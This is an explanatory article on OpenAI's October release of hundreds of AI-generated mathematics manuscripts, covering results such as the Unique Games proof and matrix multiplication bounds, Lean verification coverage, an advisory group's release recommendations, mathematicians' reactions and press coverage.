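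In 2002 Subhash Khot conjectured that there is no good way around this. The main paper of family 102 proves the conjecture. For any fixed $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ between 0 and 1/2, the number of labels can be chosen so that it is NP-hard to distinguish games where some labelling satisfies at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the constraints from games where no labelling satisfies more than a share $\delta$. With $\varepsilon = \delta = 1\%$, for example, it is hard to tell a game where at least 99% of the constraints can be satisfied from one where at most 1% can.

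3SAT is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula made of clauses like "a or b or not c" can be true. The proof converts any such formula into a unique game. If the formula can be true, the game is at least 99% solvable, and otherwise it is at most 1% solvable. A fast way to tell these two kinds of game apart would therefore also solve 3SAT quickly, and a fast method for 3SAT would give one for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. "NP-hard" means hard unless P equals NP, which nobody has ruled out.

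This is a full solution with a Lean version. Aaronson recalls that many colleagues of his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, doubted the conjecture. She has worked towards a proof for as long as he has known her.

### Max-Cut and Vertex Cover

Computer scientists cared about the conjecture mainly because it implies limits on how closely efficient algorithms can approximate the best solution to a problem. The simplest example is Max-Cut, the task of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Max-Cut is a unique game with two labels, in which every link requires different labels at its ends.

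Finding the best cut is NP-hard, but in the 1990s Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a fast method that, for any input, cuts at least 87.8% as many links as the best cut, on average over its random choices. It gives each point an arrow of length one and turns the arrows so that those of linked points face away from each other as much as possible. A random plane through the centre then splits the arrows into two groups. A link whose arrows form an angle $\theta$ adds $(1-\cos\theta)/2$ to the total that the first step maximises, and the plane cuts it with probability $\theta/\pi$.

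In a ring of five points, the best cut contains four of the five links. The arrows of neighbouring points end up 144 degrees apart, so each link counts for about 0.905 and the plane cuts it with probability 0.8. Dividing the probability by the count gives a ratio of 0.884. At the worst possible angle, about 134 degrees, the count is 0.845 and the probability is 0.742, which gives the guaranteed ratio of 0.878.

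For years nobody knew whether any method could beat 0.878. In 2004 Khot and three colleagues showed that none can if the Unique Games Conjecture is true and P differs from NP. Their argument replaces each unknown of a game with a block of $2^k$ points, one for each string of k plus and minus signs, and links strings that differ in about 84.5% of their places. Separating the strings with a plus in one chosen place from those with a minus there cuts about 84.5% of the links, and the chosen place can represent the unknown's label. If no single place has much influence on a cut, the cut can contain only about 74.2% of the links, the share cut by a majority vote over all the places.

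Constraints in a unique game match labels one to one, so they also match the places of one block with those of another. If the game has good labels, the resulting network has a cut containing close to 84.5% of the links, and otherwise no cut contains much more than 74.2%. The ratio between these figures is 0.878, so a method that always found a cut better than 0.878 times the best one could tell the two kinds of game apart. The same formula gives the worst angle for the algorithm and the best choice of links for the hardness proof, so the algorithm's guarantee equals the limit set by the proof.

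The Vertex Cover problem is to choose as few points in a network as possible so that every link has at least one chosen end. A simple method takes any link with neither end chosen, chooses both ends, and repeats until every link has a chosen end. The links it picks share no points, and any solution must include at least one end of each, so the method never chooses more than twice as many points as necessary. It does choose twice as many in a network with a single link, where one point would be enough. Khot and Oded Regev showed two decades ago that if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, guaranteeing any fixed factor below two is NP-hard.

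Both limits would still hold if the proof of the conjecture contained a mistake, because the direct proofs in family 102 start from older hardness theorems. But the conjecture has wider uses. Aaronson explains that, for a whole range of optimisation problems, it implies nobody can do even slightly better than semidefinite programming, the technique that positions the arrows in the Max-Cut method.

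### The proof and the race to publish before it

On the evening of the release, Moshkovitz sent her husband her first impressions of the paper, which she found so badly written that she could not read it without help from an AI model. Older hardness arguments use the blocks of $2^k$ strings, called the long code, or a more compact version called the short code. The new proof replaces these with what she described as a bizarre recursive construction, but she thought a proof with a more natural code might exist.

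Gasarch (2026) reports in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written version and got one. In January 2026, Gasarch had expected a proof in 10 to 20 years.

Dor Minzer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and two doctoral students had meanwhile come close, with an important related result that they were still writing up. On 11 September, Minzer heard that OpenAI might have a proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026). Three days later, the team posted a 95-page preprint with a note that the mathematics was complete but the presentation was not yet what they wanted, according to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026).

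Their theorem is about 4-to-1 games, where fixing the label at one end of a constraint can leave up to four choices at the other. It implies that, for networks that can be coloured with three colours so that linked points always differ, finding a valid colouring is NP-hard even with a million colours, or any other fixed number. The October release includes a family on this colouring problem (106) and a stronger theorem for 2-to-1 games (105), but the humans' preprint came out nine days before OpenAI's main Unique Games paper, which is dated 23 September.

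### Multiplying matrices

Multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers by the school method takes about $n^3$ multiplications, so doubling n makes the work eight times as large. If each grid is cut into four blocks, this method needs eight products of blocks. In the late 1960s Volker Strassen found a method that needs only seven. Applying it repeatedly to smaller blocks reduces the exponent from 3 to $\log_2 7$, or about 2.81.

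| Method | Exponent | Growth in work when n doubles |
|---|---|---|
| School method | 3 | 8 times |
| Strassen | 2.807 | 7 times |
| Google DeepMind, August 2026 | 2.37117 | 5.17 times |
| October release (family 107) | 2.25 | 4.76 times |

The gain over the August record is small each time n doubles, but it compounds. If n becomes about a thousand times as large, the work grows by a factor of 13.7 million under the old exponent and 5.9 million under the new one. The new exponent is unlikely to make software faster, because it leaves out constant factors, which can be enormous. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results.

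The theorem has a Lean version. It first covered matrices of complex numbers, and a later paper extended it to all fields (number systems with the usual four operations). In October it was a partial result, since many experts believed the true exponent was 2.

On 24 November OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4 for methods that use only arithmetic. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), a post by Gasarch, reports that any method built from the four arithmetic operations needs at least $n^{2.25}/2$ multiplications or divisions. Methods that work directly on the bits of the numbers could still be faster. Gasarch had suspected in October that 2.25 might be the final answer, because it is a much prettier number than 2.37117, but he had never considered that someone might prove it.

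The Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, has a similar history. The standard method from the 1960s takes about $n\log n$ steps, or 20 million for a million data points. The October release improved this to roughly $n(\log n)^{0.9999999999999}$. For a million points that would save a tiny fraction of one step, but it showed that $n\log n$ is not the limit. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reports that OpenAI found the limit in November. The number of basic operations grows roughly like $n\sqrt{\log n}$, and a matching lower bound rules out anything substantially better.

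### Randomness and memory

Family 103 shows that random choices do not let a computer solve more problems when its memory is proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. That much memory can hold a few positions in the input but not a copy of it.

Random choices can save memory. Suppose a maze has 1,000 junctions and 1,500 corridors, and a computer has to find out whether one junction can be reached from another. Marking the visited junctions would take 1,000 bits. But a walker who chooses a random corridor at every junction will on average visit every reachable junction within about three million steps. The computer only has to remember where the walker is and how many steps have passed, which takes a little over 30 bits.

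In 2005 Omer Reingold proved that a fixed rule can replace the random walk in mazes like this without using much more memory. The new theorem extends this to every randomised method that uses so little memory, a result written as L = RL = BPL. L is the class of problems solvable in this much memory without random choices. RL allows random choices with errors in one direction only, and BPL allows errors in both. The best earlier general method needed memory close to $(\log n)^{3/2}$ instead of $\log n$.

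The proof that L equals BPL fully solves the problem. Fortnow marked the Unique Games and matrix results as formalized in Lean on 7 October, but not this one. Few people doubted that L equals BPL, and a group of researchers had been trying to prove it. Reingold joked to Aaronson that he had said nothing when the machines came for Navier–Stokes, but realised things were serious when they came for RL versus L.

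### Permanents and determinants

Later work surpassed the release's work on permanents (family 108) within seven weeks. The determinant of a 2-by-2 grid with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is $ad - bc$, and the permanent is $ad + bc$. For larger grids, both are sums of the same products, but half of the products have a minus sign in the determinant. These signs allow cancellations, so a computer can find the determinant of a large grid quickly, but nobody knows a fast method for the permanent.

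One way to compute a permanent is to write it as the determinant of another matrix. For example, the permanent of the 2-by-2 matrix with rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$ is $ad + bc$, which is also the determinant of the matrix with rows $(a, -b)$ and $(c, d)$. Larger permanents need larger determinants, and in the known constructions for an $n$-by-$n$ permanent, the determinant's side length grows like $2^n$. The October paper proves that the side length must grow at least as fast as $n^3$, improving on the previous best bound, which was quadratic. The result is partial because it doesn't settle the main question, which is whether some power of $n$ is enough.

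On 23 November Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant had conjectured in the late 1970s as an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. OpenAI published its own proof later the same day. Aaronson (2026) compares the two proofs in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Anthropic showed that computing the permanent by additions and multiplications takes at least $2^{c(\log n)^{4/3}}$ operations for some constant c, and OpenAI proved a lower bound of the same form with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both proofs have Lean versions.

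The new bound eventually exceeds every power of n. If c is 1 and the logarithm is to base 2, for example, it exceeds $n^3$ only when n passes $2^{27}$, or about 134 million. The October paper also covers determinants that approximate the permanent arbitrarily closely, so November's theorems may not replace it entirely.

Fortnow and Aaronson draw different conclusions about P versus NP from this. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow called the theorem the most important complexity result of the year so far, but considered P versus NP still far out of reach for humans and machines. His reason is that computations that only add and multiply may be much weaker than general ones, and some questions about them are far easier. For instance, a computer can try random numbers to check quickly whether such a computation always gives zero, while the corresponding question for simple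 logical circuits is NP-complete. On 3 December, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he repeated that people should not expect AI to settle P versus NP soon.

Aaronson wrote on 25 November that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far". He had just seen OpenAI prove a lower bound for matrix multiplication, a result he had never expected to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. Aaronson was judging how fast AI is improving, while Fortnow was judging what the known methods can do, so a model that finds a new method would prove Aaronson right without refuting Fortnow's argument.

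### Quantum computing

Aaronson, who works on quantum computing, had been interested in one of the October problems since 1998. The problem is to find how much less often a quantum computer needs to look at its input than an ordinary computer using a randomised method. For functions that give a yes-or-no answer for every possible input, researchers knew that the number of looks the ordinary computer needs is at most about the fourth power of the quantum number, but their best example reached only the third power. Family 284 has an example that comes arbitrarily close to the fourth, which closes the gap. If a quantum computer needs 100 looks, the ordinary one would need a million at the third power and nearly 100 million at the new one.

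Family 283 answers a question that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007. They asked whether a quantum computer could carry out any quantum operation efficiently if it could consult a suitable table of yes-or-no answers. The answer is yes, though most experts expected it to be no. The paper does not give an efficient way to make the table, which limits how the result can be used.

### Colourings, progressions and distances

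The method used to prove that five colours are not enough for the plane surprised Gasarch. In *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, Gasarch (2026) writes that he first assumed OpenAI had searched for a larger set of points like de Grey's, which had 1,581 points and which Jaan Parts had already reduced to 509.

The model worked with areas instead. A colouring of the plane is called measurable if the points of each colour form a set with a well-defined area. Some colourings are too irregular for this. Kenneth Falconer proved in 1981 that measurable colourings need at least five colours, but his proof did not rule out irregular colourings with four. The new proof first shows that if any valid colouring with five colours exists, then so does one that is measurable in a weaker sense. It then shows that no valid colouring with five colours is measurable in that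 weaker sense.

A theorem from 1951 then implies that some finite set of points needs six colours, though this argument doesn't produce one. The result has a Lean version. It only partially answers Nelson's question.

Gasarch considers a different theorem the most impressive of those he discusses. Erdős and Paul Turán conjectured that if the reciprocals of a set of whole numbers add up to infinity, the set contains evenly spaced sequences of every length. A set whose reciprocals have a finite sum may not. For example, the reciprocals of the square numbers add up to about 1.64, and the squares contain evenly spaced sequences of three numbers, such as 1, 25 and 49, but none of four. In 2020 Thomas Bloom and Olof Sisask proved the conjecture for sequences of three numbers, but the case of four was still open.

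Family 159 proves that any set of positive integers whose reciprocals add up to infinity contains evenly spaced sequences of every finite length, and the proof has a Lean version. The proof shows that a set without such sequences of some length must be thin. Suppose that, for every large j, the set has at most $2^j/j^2$ members between $2^j$ and $2^{j+1}$. Each member's reciprocal is at most $1/2^j$, so together they contribute at most $1/j^2$. The sum of $1/j^2$ over all j is finite, so the reciprocals of the whole set have a finite sum.

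The release also proves Erdős's conjecture on the number of different distances between points in three or more dimensions (family 166). A cube-shaped grid of 1,000 points has 499,500 pairs of points, but at most 243 different distances, because the square of each distance is a whole number no larger than 243. In general, such a grid of n points has fewer than $3n^{2/3}$ distances. Erdős conjectured that this grid has the fewest distances possible in three dimensions, up to a constant factor, and made a similar conjecture for every higher dimension. The proof had no Lean version on 9 October. Family 167 is probably only a partial result on the planar version, because Gasarch still described a small gap between the best bounds after the release.

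### A counterexample to Hadwiger's conjecture

Family 157 disproves a conjecture Hugo Hadwiger made in 1943 about colouring the points of a network so that linked points have different colours. He proposed that merging pairs of linked points and deleting points or links can turn any network that needs k colours into k points that are all linked to each other. A ring of five points, for example, needs three colours, and merging two pairs of neighbours turns it into a triangle.

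The conjecture was attractive because it would have given a single reason why networks need many colours. The case k = 5 is equivalent to the four-colour theorem, the theorem that four colours are enough for any map. Neil Robertson, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas proved the case k = 6 in 1993. Those cases remain true, so the network in the counterexample needs at least seven colours. The disproof fully resolves the conjecture as Hadwiger stated it, and it has a Lean version.

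### Choosing without a rule

The best-known result in logic, family 244, is about the axiom of choice, one of the basic assumptions of mathematics. The axiom allows mathematicians to pick one member from each of infinitely many sets at once, even if there is no rule for picking. Bertrand Russell illustrated it with infinitely many pairs of shoes and socks. One can pick the left shoe from every pair, but the two socks in a pair look the same, so picking one from every pair requires the axiom.

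The Partition Principle, which sounds much more modest, says that if a set is divided into pieces that don't overlap, there are never more pieces than members. This is obvious for finite sets, and it follows in general from the axiom of choice, which lets one pick a member from each piece. Without the axiom it can fail. In some consistent versions of set theory, the number line can be divided into more pieces than it has points.

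The axiom of choice implies the Partition Principle, and mathematicians had wondered since the early twentieth century whether the converse also holds. The title of family 244 is "The Partition Principle does not imply Choice". Proving this requires constructing a mathematical universe where the Partition Principle and the other usual axioms hold but the axiom of choice fails. That would be a full solution, though the title doesn't show whether the proof has a Lean version.

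Family 241 is about degrees of unsolvability. No program can solve the halting problem, but some problems are harder, in the sense that a program couldn't solve them even if it could look up answers to the halting problem. Logicians put two problems in the same Turing degree if the answers to either would let a program solve the other. In the 1960s Hartley Rogers asked whether the degrees can be rearranged without changing which are harder than which. The family's title, "Rigidity of the Turing degrees", means they can't, so each degree has a unique place in the ordering.

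## How the results were presented and checked

OpenAI put the October release in a GitHub repository and did not send the papers to journals. OpenAI explains in the README file how it produced the results, and an overview document lists all the families by number. The manuscripts are in a folder called "preprints", where each has its own subfolder with a title and a date. Another folder holds the Lean files, with notes that seem to use the same family numbers. OpenAI keeps a revision history in a separate file.

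To look up the zeta-function result, for example, a visitor finds number 003 in the overview, then opens the subfolder titled "The Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis", dated 30 September, and page 003 of the Lean notes. Family 004, on equations with solutions in fractions, takes more work to look up because its argument runs across three subfolders. One of these is dated after the release, so the dates seem to be those of each paper's latest version. A reader can tell from them that a proof existed by a certain day, but not when the model found it.

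OpenAI warns in the README that the manuscripts are at different stages of verification. *OpenAI Math Collection* quotes its caution that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Journals try to find such issues before publication, and a paper's authors are responsible for any that remain, but the October manuscripts name no authors. Henry Wilton complains in Proofs and Prompts that this implies mathematics is no longer a human endeavour. It also means that a specialist who gets stuck on page 50 has no particular person to ask.

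OpenAI added a summary of the model's reasoning for ten results. Leech and colleagues object to calling these summaries "reasoning traces", because a trace would be the full text the model wrote while working. They estimate very roughly that a result took 1 to 20 million tokens (word fragments), and a million tokens is about 750,000 English words. A summary short enough to read in an evening therefore leaves out nearly all of that text, including most of the dead ends.

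### How much of the release has a Lean version

OpenAI counts 300 of the 719 manuscripts as having their main result checked in Lean, which is the source of the usual 42% figure for Lean coverage. About 419 manuscripts have no Lean check of their main result.

*OpenAI et les maths* (2026), a French article published by Actu Alt Plus on 8 October, gives a much lower figure of 162 formalized manuscripts out of 722, or 22%. OpenAI might have added 138 formalizations within a day or so, but it seems more likely that the two figures measure different things. If the Lean notes are organized by family, counting them would give the number of formalized families. The 162 would then be 44% of the 372 families, which is close to OpenAI's share. Each formalized family would have 1.85 formalized results on average, close to the average of 1.9 manuscripts per family. This is only a guess, but it would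 make both figures right.

Coverage has probably risen since, as translating proofs into Lean has become easier. On 11 November, *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, ran an article about AI models that "autoformalize" proofs, meaning they write the Lean version themselves.

The 419 results without a Lean version are probably not a random sample. A proof that uses a lot of recent theory is hard to formalize, because someone has to put that theory into Lean first. This may be why the main results on the Hodge conjecture and Hilbert's tenth problem had no Lean version in October. A failed attempt at formalization can also expose a mistake. Both effects make the error rate among the 419 hard to guess, though it is surely higher than among the 300 with a Lean version.

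### Whether the Lean files prove the right statements

Someone who wants to rely on a Lean file has to rerun the check, look for hidden assumptions, and read the statement.

Running the check again guards against a faulty installation or a misreported result. An outsider has done this for the zeta-function proof.

A Lean proof can contain hidden assumptions because a programmer can write "sorry" where a proof should be, or declare a difficult lemma to be an axiom, and Lean will accept the rest of the file. These gaps are useful while a formalization is under way. They are also easy to detect, because a single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and the list shows whether "sorry" was used.

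Some gaps are acceptable if everyone knows about them. AGMAI, the group at the Institute for Advanced Study that advised OpenAI, gives an example in its recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026): a paper formalized except for standard results that mathematicians already accept. Leech and colleagues describe the Lean certificates in the October release as complete, which suggests that they have no such gaps.

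The last step is to read the statement, and here a program can help only a little. For the zeta function, the statement amounts to this:

$$\text{if } \operatorname{Re}(s) > \tfrac{7}{8}, \text{ then } \zeta(s) \neq 0.$$

Even this short formal statement should be checked at s = 1. The zeta function is infinite there, but a function in Lean must have a finite value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it one. If that value were zero, the statement would be false at s = 1. The value is about −0.98, so the statement doesn't need to exclude that point.

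AGMAI asked laboratories to accompany each formalization with a "challenge file" that contains the definitions and the statement but no proof. A program called comparator checks that the Lean proof establishes exactly this statement and uses only permitted axioms. A mathematician then needs to compare only the short challenge file with the original problem.

Nobody had confirmed this match for the release by 10 October, but the job is manageable. If a specialist spent a whole day on each of the 300 statements, the work would take 300 working days, a bit more than one person's working year, and many people could share it. Reading the 419 other manuscripts line by line would take far longer.

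Mathematicians who met at Harvard on 22 and 23 October took a similar view of the division of labour. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), which summarises the conclusions of 32 participants from universities, government and industry, recommends formal proof as a supplement to existing practice. It also calls for subject experts to guide the building of formal libraries. They would help most with the definitions that Mathlib lacks.

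### One prompt, one agent, three hours

According to Slashdot, OpenAI said that almost all of the results came from a single agent and a single prompt each. Dent writes "most" instead of "almost all", which could mean a much smaller share. The zeta-function proof is the only exception that Leech and colleagues mention.

The average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro measures computing power, not elapsed time. Leech and colleagues point out that this average rules out the 10,000-agent approach OpenAI had used on the Navier–Stokes problem. Three hours divided among 10,000 agents would give each about one second.

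The estimated total is also small compared with the millions of dollars that TechSpot reports OpenAI spent on Navier–Stokes. At the rough estimate of $100 to $1,000 per result, the successful runs for 372 families would have cost between $37,000 and $372,000. If "result" means manuscript, the upper end is $719,000. These sums leave out the failed attempts.

A few results could have taken far longer than the average. If the zeta-function proof had taken 500 hours and the other 371 families 1.7 hours each, the average would still be about three hours. OpenAI may also have left the proof out of the average.

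A "single prompt" can be long, and engineers may have refined it over many trials on other problems. OpenAI published the prompt for an earlier proof, and Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that most of it was "scaffolding" meant to get the model to put in enough effort. If the October prompts were similar, much of the human work went into a template that OpenAI could reuse thousands of times, so each problem would have required little human work, but still some.

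It is also unclear how much of the work came from the single prompt. The repository contains finished papers and Lean files, and a separate run may have polished the text or translated the proof into Lean. OpenAI's claim could be true of the search for a proof but not of these later stages.

Outsiders can't test any of this without the model, because a test would involve giving it the same prompt several times and counting how often it finds a proof. Even with access, researchers could repeat only the ten results for which they have prompts. Scientific American was suitably careful in the passage on Slashdot, writing that a single agent "would be" a striking difference from the Navier–Stokes effort.

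### The advisory group's recommendations

AGMAI, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, began after an open letter, "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics", which more than two dozen Fields medallists signed. OpenAI approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board, and with OpenAI's agreement they formed an independent group instead. The group's nine members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. It offers advice to any AI company but has no decision-making power.

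Some mathematicians suspected that the group was not really independent. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, replied that the members receive no money and, apart from confidentiality requirements, have signed nothing that limits what they say in public.

The group asked mathematicians how AI laboratories should release results and received over 600 replies. It published its recommendations on 29 September and said a "clear plurality" of respondents supported them, meaning more than supported any alternative, but not necessarily more than half.

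AGMAI recommends that a mathematician who fully understands a paper post it, send it to a journal and give talks about it, as usual. Most of the October manuscripts are papers that nobody yet understands. For such papers, AGMAI made a list of requests, which OpenAI said it had drawn on. The table compares the main requests with the release.

| AGMAI's request | October release |
|---|---|
| Name the model | No name, only "internal frontier model" |
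| Publish the prompts for each result | Prompts for ten results |
| Publish at least a summary of the reasoning for each result | Summaries for the same ten |
| Give the time and estimated cost for each result | Estimates in ChatGPT Pro usage, with an average of about three hours |
| Use a repository that no AI laboratory controls | OpenAI's own GitHub repository |
| Record changes and give papers permanent identifiers | A revision history and a protocol for citations |
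| Formalize proofs as far as possible and state which ones lack a Lean version | 300 main results out of 719 manuscripts |
| Explain how the problems were chosen and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve | About 4,000 problems attempted, with no account of the choice |
| Cite related ideas and write papers in the usual style | Uneven, with a promise to improve in future releases |
| Pay for work that helps people understand the results | A promise to fund workshops, conferences and special programs |
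| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Declined |

Accounts of the release differ on whether OpenAI published any prompts. It probably published ten, which Leech and colleagues found in the repository. That is less than 3% of the number of families. OpenAI's announcement mentions the ten reasoning summaries but no prompts, though it introduces its list with the word "include", so the list may not be complete.

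OpenAI could easily have supplied the missing items in the first three rows. If nearly every result came from one prompt each, the company must have a few hundred prompts on file, and naming a model takes one line. It may have withheld the prompts because they would help competitors get more out of their own models. Sutherland's description of the earlier prompt suggests that prompting tricks have some value.

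The request for independent hosting would have been harder to meet in the seven days between the recommendations and the release. GitHub records every change to a repository, but the owner can rewrite that record or delete the repository. A scholarly archive would keep each version and give it a permanent identifier, so a later paper could cite a proof without the risk that it disappears. OpenAI said it was still looking for a community-run alternative that met the group's guidelines. The Harvard summit later recommended that mathematicians build connected, curated repositories of their own.

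Wilton, after a quick look, thought the write-ups "vary wildly in quality". OpenAI had less excuse for the bad writing than for the poor citations. AGMAI argued that a laboratory can easily improve a first draft with a language model and should not leave that to mathematicians. Fortnow's experience supports this, since he got a clearer version of the Unique Games paper simply by asking Claude. Improving citations takes more care, because a model may use an idea without knowing its source, and a specialist may be the only person who recognises it.

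AGMAI and OpenAI disagree about testing advanced problems on proprietary models, and no change in the format of a release could satisfy both. AGMAI says that ideally laboratories would not test such problems on models that other researchers can't use. OpenAI answered in its announcement that these tests are important for developing tools that will advance the sciences.

### Arguments over publishing everything at once

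Wilton makes the fullest case against the bulk release. He argues that open problems give mathematicians structure, long-term goals and a way to measure progress, and that they are valuable because generations of mathematicians made them so. He says AI was always going to be a shock, but releasing hundreds of papers in one day left the community no time to prepare. He expects that checking and digesting the proofs he cares about will take months.

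The Association for Human Mathematics also condemned the release. "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done," it said in a statement that Aaronson quotes. He mocks the statement by imagining G. H. Hardy asking the self-taught Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan who had requested all his strange identities. Aaronson thinks mathematicians should press AI companies hard to behave better, but he also expects that people who understood the new ideas could do many things with them.

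The comparison with Ramanujan is a good reply to the complaint that nobody asked for the results, since mathematicians rarely wait for a request. It is a weaker reply to Wilton's complaint, because Hardy had years to study one correspondent's results, while the October release has 719 manuscripts and no author to talk to.

Several of Wilton's objections would apply equally to a slow release. OpenAI could publish one paper a month and still leave out the authors' names, skip the journals and say nothing about failed attempts. His complaint about journals is also in tension with his complaint about volume. If OpenAI had submitted all 719 manuscripts and each needed two referees, journals would have had to find referees for 1,438 reports.

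Bulk publication takes away time, but a slower schedule might not give it back. Releasing one family of results a week would have taken more than seven years, and doctoral students would meanwhile have unknowingly worked on problems that OpenAI had already solved. OpenAI could have published a list of the solved problems first and the proofs later, but then people would have known that answers existed without being able to read them.

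Something similar happened in September, when OpenAI announced that its model had resolved more than 100 open problems but didn't say which ones. AGMAI asked about exactly that situation in its survey, and the first principle it drew from the replies is that laboratories should release significant results as soon as they responsibly can. This is a good argument for publishing the October results quickly, and it comes from mathematicians rather than OpenAI, but it doesn't excuse the missing prompts or the poor exposition.

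Other reactions in Proofs and Prompts don't fit as easily on either side. Nicholas Williams welcomed the new facts but wrote that the goal must always be human understanding, and he was sad for people who like to solve problems. Henry Bradford worried most about young mathematicians, who need years to learn the subject and may no longer see a reason to. Daniel Litt, an editor of Epoch AI's benchmark of open problems, seems to have been more interested in the release as a measurement. Leech and colleagues link to a post of his with the phrase "the most significant measure of the impact of […] a technology over a decade". One can agree with that and still dislike how OpenAI published the papers.

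Releasing the 719 manuscripts in small batches would have eased Bradford's worry only slightly, because a student choosing a thesis topic would still have to consider what the model could do next year.

### How the press described the release

OpenAI described the results modestly on 6 October and did not give a count of solved problems. Two weeks earlier, it had used stronger wording, saying that the model had "resolved" more than 100 problems.

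News outlets reported different counts. TechSpot's headline gave 722 papers, which was correct at the time. Slashdot reported 372 results that "either resolve or make substantial progress on" open problems, a close match to the families. The Straits Times reported more than 350 findings and Signal Desk reported nearly 400 results, both fair roundings of 372.

Other headlines were about the shock the results caused. Cawley (2026), in *Has OpenAI started the 'mathpocalypse'?*, refers to AI's "solving of iconic math problems" but does not mention the partial results. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) asks whether this is the "mathocalypse", a word Aaronson had used as a title the day after the release.

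Reports of progress on the Millennium Prize Problems were also easy to misread. TechSpot reported advances related to three of the five problems that remained after Navier–Stokes, but added that this did not mean OpenAI had solved all three. Two of them are the Riemann hypothesis and the Hodge conjecture. The third is probably the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, because the release contains a theorem about elliptic curves that supports it in special cases.

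The claim that OpenAI solved 719 problems appears in none of these headlines. It probably developed in two steps. First, wording like Palazzolo's made it natural to assume one solution per paper. Then three withdrawals changed the number to 719, and the new figure spread together with the Lean count. Signal Desk's phrase "300 top-line results out of 719 manuscripts" compares results with manuscripts, so it is easy to read as 300 checked results out of 719. Without the word "manuscripts", it becomes a claim about 719 results, which is easily reworded as "719 problems solved".

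## How the release compares with earlier batches of AI-solved problems

In October 2025, a year before the release, Kevin Weil, then a vice-president of OpenAI, wrote on social media that GPT‑5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The model had searched the literature and found papers that already contained the answers. Weil deleted his post after Bloom, whose website listed the problems as open, replied that this meant only that he knew of no solution.

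Finding those papers was useful, but it produced no new mathematics. A Lean check would not have exposed the mistake, because a proof from an old paper can also pass. Likewise, the 300 Lean checks in the October release show that the theorems are true, but not that nobody had proved them before.

The table compares the 2025 claim with the batches that followed. A dash means the accounts discussed below contain no figure or description for that entry.

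| Batch | Solved | Source of the problems | Attempted | Full or partial | Check | Human part | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős claim, October 2025 | None (10 claimed) | Erdős problems website | — | Answers already in print | Bloom's reply | — | — |
| First Proof, February 2026 | Probably 5 or more | Unpublished questions from mathematicians | 10 | Full | Expert review | Hints, feedback, choice of best attempt | — |
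| Unit distances, May | 1 | Selected Erdős problems | — | Full | Expert review | Choice of the subset | Reportedly under $1,000 |
| Jacobian conjecture, July | 1 | One mathematician's choice | — | Full | — | Prompting Claude | — |
| Ten results, 1 August | 10 | Problems stuck for a decade or more | About 500 (hearsay) | Mixed | Lean for all 10 | Help with the manuscripts | About $2,000 for all 10 |
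| Navier–Stokes, September | 1, plus an Euler problem | Millennium Prize Problems and others | 6 prize problems and some others | Full | Lean | Steering groups of agents | Millions of dollars |
| October release | 372 families, some only in part | Not disclosed | About 4,000 | 63% full | Lean for 300 of 719 manuscripts | Usually one prompt | Very roughly $100–$1,000 per result |
| 26 October | 3 | — | — | Full, but only half of a prize problem | Lean for all 3 | Outside experts to organise the review | — |

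First Proof was a test with a fixed set of questions, so its score includes the failures. Most of the other rows list announced successes, and a batch of one problem is very little evidence of how often a model succeeds.

### AI's share of the solved Erdős problems

Since Weil's post, AI systems have solved Erdős problems that had no known solution. Their share of recent solutions is hard to determine because the website's count of newly solved problems includes new proofs and rediscovered old ones, and AI has contributed to both.

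The 68 conjectures that Bloom picked for a benchmark in August 2026 give a narrower estimate of AI's share. By 29 October, 17 of them had solutions. Astra had found five, and the October release probably settled at least another eight, so AI probably accounts for at least 13 of the 17, or about three quarters. This assumes that the eight matching families prove the results stated in their titles. The share among easier Erdős problems could be quite different, since more people can solve those without AI.

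### First Proof

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of overlooked papers by using questions with no published answers. In it, 11 mathematicians posed ten questions that had come up in their own research and kept the answers encrypted while others tried to solve them. The mathematicians already had a proof for each question, so these were not open problems, but no model could have seen the proofs in its training data.

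OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten and posted its attempts on 14 February, nine days after the paper appeared. OpenAI first thought six were probably correct. After the First Proof team published its commentary and others examined the proofs, OpenAI accepted that its answer to problem 2 was wrong. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) revises the count to at least five proofs with a high chance of being correct (problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10), with several others still under review.

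One of the six proofs in which the company had some confidence failed within a week. Without Lean versions, only specialists reading the proofs could find such an error. Ten proofs are few enough to check this way, but the October release had around 419 manuscripts whose main result had no Lean check.

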